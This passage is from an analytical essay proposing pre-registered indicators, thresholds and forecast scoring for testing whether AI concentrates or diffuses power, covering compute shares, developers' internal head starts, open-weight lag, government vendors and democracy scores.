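| Chip supply | Largest supplier's share of AI compute | Epoch AI | Quarterly | 81% at most |
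| Company vendors | Top four vendors' share of AI vendors named in annual reports | Company filings | Yearly | 59% (2025) |
| Government vendors | Top five vendors' share of US federal AI contract value | Contract records | Yearly | Not yet calculated |
| **What checks remain** | | | | |
| Limits on leaders | Change in V-Dem's constraints scores where governments use much AI, minus the change elsewhere | V-Dem | Yearly | Not yet calculated |
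| Outside scrutiny | Share of leading developers whose legally required reports cover their best internal model | Reports under state laws | About quarterly | Not yet counted |
| **Who gains** | | | | |
| Labour's share | Workers' share of US output | National accounts | Quarterly | About 60% |
| Help by standing | Models' refusal rate for dominant users minus the rate for newcomers | *PowerBench* | With each rerun | Slightly above zero |

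Each indicator has two thresholds for the end of 2028, with an undecided band between them. The control is a series that helps distinguish the claim from a rival explanation.

| Indicator | Concentration | Diffusion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned | 80% or more | 71% or less | Three largest cloud companies' share of all cloud computing |
| Compute used | 50% or more | 30% or less | Share used by smaller AI developers |
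| Head start | 9 months or more | 3 months or less | The same delay for the companies' smaller models |
| Open-weight lag | 12 months or more | 4 months or less | Lag on tests whose questions are public |
| Chip supply | 85% or more | 65% or less | Largest supplier's share of ordinary server processors |
| Company vendors | 70% or more | 50% or less | The same share for ordinary business software |
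| Government vendors | Up 10 points | Down 10 points | The same share for other federal IT contracts |
| Limits on leaders | −0.05 or lower | Zero or higher | The same difference in the years before adoption |
| Outside scrutiny | Half or fewer | Nine in ten or more | Share of released models with a published safety report |
| Labour's share | 57% or less | 59% or more | Labour's share in industries that use little AI |
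| Help by standing | −5 points or lower | +5 points or higher | The same gap on requests that shift no power |

The thresholds for compute ownership are based partly on past data. The five largest owners' share rose by eight points in the seven quarters to the end of 2025, and at that pace it would reach about 85% by the end of 2028. A reading of 80% then would mean the share had risen at about two-thirds of its past pace, and a reading of 71% would mean it had stopped rising. Most of the other thresholds are judgements, because the data series are too short or do not exist yet.

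The choice of unit can also decide a result in advance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used compute worth about 6.1 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Their shares were as concentrated as those of 4.5 equal-sized users. But this measure can never exceed five when it covers only five developers, so it could show concentration but hardly any diffusion. Measuring the developers' share of the world's compute avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by then. Other makers supplied about a fifth of the world's compute, so the total was at least 16 million and the five developers used less than 40% of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* suggests that the top developers may capture a much larger share within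 a few years, and the 50% threshold would test that.

### How far ahead of the public

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave access only to selected cybersecurity partners.

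The gap between internal and public models may since have grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at the two companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Mills also reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and that an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

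Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, predicts that the delay before models are released will lengthen, because release requires safeguards, legal work and extra training for everyday tasks, which slow a company's own research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected companies to release them.

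Averaging the delays of released models would miss the case that worries people, in which a company keeps its best model to itself. Suppose a company released four models after two, two, three and three months of internal use, and has used a fifth, its best, internally for 14 months without releasing it. The average delay is 2.5 months and will stay there however long the company withholds the fifth model. A better measure is the time, as of a chosen date, since the company first used a model that outperforms everything it offers the public, which in this example is 14 months.

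The comparison also has to use test scores, not product names. One of the interviewed researchers expected companies to keep their best model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, in which case the gap would seem to have closed if measured by release dates alone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates unreleased models from models that companies use for their own research, which the public may also have. Only the unreleased models count toward the head start. Insiders also use versions with few safeguards, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls "helpful-only", and those need a separate record.

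A company may hold back a model because it is dangerous or because it wants an advantage. The reading counts as evidence of concentration in both cases, since insiders have a capability that outsiders lack, but judging the company's motive requires other evidence.

Regulators may supply some of the data. Laws in California and New York require developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws let developers decide most of the content and redact what they publish. The scrutiny indicator therefore counts only reports that cover a developer's most capable internal model.

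### A lag that depends on the test

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from four to ten months. The average lag since January 2026 has been four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on its cyber index at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the lag in cyber skills is four to seven months and shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that the gap between top models is shrinking, and that the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed.

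The largest difference in measured lag comes from whether developers can see the questions. *How far behind are open models*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Some developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them. If the lag shrank only on public tests, that would suggest better test preparation rather than diffusion, so the public tests serve as the control. Whoever runs the set should also choose one test at the outset and keep it, because switching from a general index to a cyber index could add two or three months to the measured lag.

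### Who supplies the government

American agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The latest lists 3,611 uses, of which 102 run on versions of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that the Defense Department accounts for about 99% of the potential value of federal AI contracts, so the inventory leaves out nearly all of that value.

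Contract records are the better source, but they need careful reading. Denford and colleagues report that obligated spending rose almost elevenfold, from $675 million in their 2024 batch to $7.2 billion in their 2026 batch. The first batch covers about 20 months and the second about 30, so monthly spending rose about sevenfold. They also selected contracts whose descriptions mention AI, and vendors may now use the term more freely. This kind of search also misses AI added to existing software. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies sometimes set out to buy AI and sometimes got it because the industry brought it to them.

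In these records, a few large vendors hold much of the contract value, but 87% of vendors have only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues regard the many small vendors as a sign of a healthy market. But small vendors may do little to limit the large ones, so the indicator tracks the share of contract value rather than the number of vendors.

A forced switch would show dependence more directly than any share. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software. Replacing Claude within weeks would suggest that agencies had not depended on it much, while continued difficulty a year later would suggest that they had. The order also shows that a government can hold considerable power over an AI company.

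Private companies disclose less. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted the AI vendors that companies named in their 2025 annual reports. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. All other vendors together had 154 mentions, so the top four had 59% of the total. Only 19.2% of the reports named a vendor, so this share could change simply because different companies began to disclose. The yearly comparison should therefore cover only companies that named a vendor in both years.

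### Separating AI's effect from everything else

US federal agencies reported twice as many uses of AI in their 2025 inventories as in their 2024 ones. Over the same year, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy score for the United States fell by 0.18, the largest drop of any country. A poorly designed indicator set would lead its users to attribute that drop to the increase in AI use.

Timing is the quickest check on whether AI explains the fall. GAO reports that agencies also more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, but the score fell by only about 0.04 that year. In 2025, after a new administration took office, AI use grew at a similar rate and the score fell more than four times as much. AI use also doesn't match well with where the score fell. The health department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most AI use, while the sharpest falls were in the ratings of oversight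 of the president, including investigations by Congress.

This does not prove that AI had no effect. It may have let officials carry out orders with fewer staff, for instance in law enforcement. Anyone who claims it did should name specific cases, such as a task that officials refused to do and software then did.

An analyst with data from several countries can compare changes rather than levels, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the score for constraints on leaders fell by 0.06 in the three years after governments adopted AI widely, and by 0.03 over the same years in countries that used little AI. The adopters' extra fall is 0.03. But if their scores had already fallen by 0.02 more than the others' in the three years before adoption, only 0.01 of that could be due to AI. Checking the earlier years therefore matters as much as the comparison itself.

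Even then, causation may run the other way, because a leader who wants to escape oversight may buy more surveillance software. Studying vendor-driven adoption partly avoids this problem. If a supplier adds AI to its office software for every government that already uses it, those governments adopt AI because of a purchase they made years earlier, not because of their leaders' current plans. Comparing them with governments that chose another supplier would be fairer, though the choice of supplier is not random.

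Countries also need a consistent measure of AI use, which nobody has yet. In the United States, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 21 agencies reporting AI uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025. Some of the growth in reported uses therefore comes from agencies that had not reported before, and a sound series would follow only those that reported every year.

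The remaining comparison is with earlier technologies. The studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence* suggest that American firms' average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in recent years, and that more than three-quarters of industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s. One of the studies ties the decline in labour's share of income to the growth of a few very profitable firms since the early 1980s. These trends began long before today's AI, so a falling labour share is evidence about AI only if the fall is faster than in the era of personal computers and the internet, and faster in industries that use AI heavily.

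### Why regime decline would take thirteen years to test

The outcome that people fear most is also the slowest to test. In V-Dem's data, about 4% of countries move down its four-step scale of regimes in any two-year window. Suppose that heavy use of AI doubles this to 8%. A usual standard for a statistical test is 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of country-windows (one country in one two-year window) needed in each group is then

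*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks and 7.85 follows from the chosen standard. With 4% and 8%, *n* is about 550. V-Dem's model covers 169 countries, so splitting them in half gives about 85 per group in each window, and the test needs six and a half windows.

| Risk with little AI | Risk with much AI | Country-windows per group | Years needed |
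|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 550 | 13 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,860 | 44 |
| 1.4% | 2.8% | 1,640 | 39 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 5 |

The last two rows use the quietest and the worst years in V-Dem's data. Thirteen years is optimistic, because few governments will be heavy users at first. With 30 heavy users and 139 others, the wait grows to about 27 years. The formula also treats countries as independent, although coups and uprisings often spread between neighbours. And by 2040 the countries that now use little AI will probably use a lot of it, which would leave no comparison group.

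Continuous scores need less data than rare events. If two-year changes in V-Dem's constraints scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and heavy use of AI lowers the scores by 0.02 on average over that period, about 100 country-windows per group would be enough to detect the effect. With 169 countries, that would take two windows, or four years. The conclusion would be weaker, however, because a fall of 0.02 is far less serious than a breakdown of democracy.

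The claim that AI models favour people who are already powerful could be tested within months. Models refuse about 14% of *PowerBench*'s power-shifting requests, and detecting a five-percentage-point gap around that average requires roughly 740 answers per group. One run on 24 models yields almost 14,000 answers. These are not independent, since many models answer the same request, but the sample is large enough to account for that.

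Compute, chip supply and the open-weight lag are each a single worldwide figure, so they need no sample of countries, and their uncertainty comes from estimation. OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was 1.7 million H100-equivalents, against 1.6 million for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, so OpenAI's lead could easily be an estimation error. The sides' predictions have to differ by more than this error for the data to show by early 2029 which side was right.

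### Registering, forecasting and scoring

Medical researchers register the outcomes of a clinical trial before they enrol patients, so that they can't later pick whichever looks best. Opponents can also design a test together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted as adversarial collaboration. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published such a test in *Nature*. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness had helped to design it, and the results challenged central claims of both theories. V-Dem's researchers did something similar on a smaller scale in their survey of experts, with advice from two critics.

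The same practices would suit a dispute about AI and power:

1. **Register.** The organisers publish a dated document that fixes each definition, data source, threshold and control, and the analysis they will run.
2. **Let both sides choose.** Supporters of concentration and of diffusion each nominate indicators that they expect to favour their view. A referee acceptable to both settles disputes about wording.
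3. **Forecast.** Each side gives probabilities for the three possible results of every indicator.
4. **Publish the parts.** Every reading comes out with its control before anyone calculates a total.
5. **Score every year.** The organisers publish yearly readings, let both sides update their forecasts, and score the old forecasts along with the new.

Indicators that measure developers' compute need to define which computers count. Cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for other customers, and Epoch AI calculates that its estimates could move by 10% to 25% depending on whether it counts the computers used for this. Epoch had partly followed the companies' own accounts, which differ in how they treat the arrangement. Until April 2026, OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, and it now receives none. A rule that counted compute wherever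 a developer earned revenue would record a fall in OpenAI's capacity when only a contract had changed.

The forecasts help select indicators as well as score people. The organisers should drop any indicator for which both sides make the same forecast, as they probably would for rising investment in AI. Suppose instead that, for compute ownership, those who expect concentration give the concentration threshold a 60% chance, the middle band 30% and the diffusion threshold 10%, while those who expect diffusion give 15%, 35% and 50%. The table shows their Brier scores, averaged over the three results, beside those of someone who thinks all three equally likely.

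| Result at the end of 2028 | Concentration side | Diffusion side | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Between 71% and 80% | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 71% or less | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

When a result falls in the middle band, both sides score worse than a forecaster with no opinion. So a wide band doesn't let forecasters avoid being scored, and a side that expects many unclear results has a reason to say so.

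The organisers will also have to retire indicators. They could retire one if its source stops publishing, if the source changes its method so much that old and new readings are no longer comparable, if both sides' forecasts for it converge, or if there is evidence of gaming. They should announce the decision before the next reading and, where possible, run any replacement alongside the old series for at least a year. Scores already earned stay in the record.

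### Gaming and missing data

Companies have reasons to look less powerful than they are, and some will withhold data, but they can't control every source. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, but Epoch AI also estimated it from cloud spending. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. They differed more for the end of 2024, at about 384,000 and 506,000. Anthropic's figure is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. The memo implied that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. An indicator set that relied on either source alone could badly misjudge the leaders' relative size.

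Missing data can make a result meaningless even when nobody intends to deceive. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* shows that agencies named a vendor for only 115 of the 445 federal AI systems they designated high-impact. Some entries read "Law Enforcement Sensitive" or "AI Service Provider". The Japanese company NEC appears in at least nine rows, but a search for the exact entry "NEC" would find only five, because other rows add a comment or spell out the name. NEC's share of all high-impact systems could be anywhere from about 2%, if it supplied none of the systems with a blank vendor field, to about 76%, if it supplied all of them.

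No threshold can be tested reliably against a range that wide. The organisers should publish both ends of the range and call the indicator undecided if they fall on different sides of a threshold. They could also report the proportion of missing values as a separate series. It would be unfair to count blanks as evidence of concentration, since agencies may leave a field blank for mundane reasons. A rise in blanks for AI systems but not for other software would be more suspicious.

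Several indicators in the set are hard to game. A company can't easily hide a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, and it can't easily prepare for the private tests used to measure the open-weight lag, as long as the tests' owners keep the questions secret and replace any that leak.

### Arbitrary thresholds

Any threshold for AI concentration is arbitrary, since little changes when five companies' share of the world's compute rises from 79% to 80%. The US threshold for a highly concentrated market is also arbitrary, and authorities changed it in 2023, but it is useful because firms know it before they plan a merger. AI thresholds are useful for the same reason, provided they don't change before the deadline.

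The organisers can limit the harm from a badly placed threshold by reporting whether other thresholds would have changed the verdict. If compute ownership ends at 81%, for example, they should report that a threshold of 82% would have reversed it. Both sides can also forecast the number itself, such as a median of 84% with a 90% range from 76% to 90%. Scoring these forecasts doesn't require a threshold, although people still need one to decide when to act.

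### Acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting thirteen years for proof is dangerous, because a small group could entrench itself in that time. But a decision doesn't need the standard of proof that a scientific paper does. If a rule requiring armies to buy AI from several suppliers always worked and cost 5% as much as the harm it would prevent, an analyst who put the probability of that harm at 20% would already have enough reason to adopt it.

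Cheap and reversible measures, such as reporting rules or using several suppliers, therefore need little evidence. Expensive measures that are hard to undo need more, partly because a measure against one danger can worsen another. For example, if companies withheld their best models to protect the public, their head start over the public would grow without limit. Patel instead proposes that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too poorly controlled for the public is also too poorly controlled to train the next one. Some of Mills's sources, however, think the most advanced models are too dangerous for any public release.

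The indicators can't settle that disagreement about safety, but they can track how each policy affects the distribution of power. When a government adopts a waiting rule, it could register a prediction, for instance that the head start will fall below four months within a year and that the open-weight lag will shrink as more people study the best models. If neither happens, the rule has failed to spread power more widely, whatever its effect on safety.
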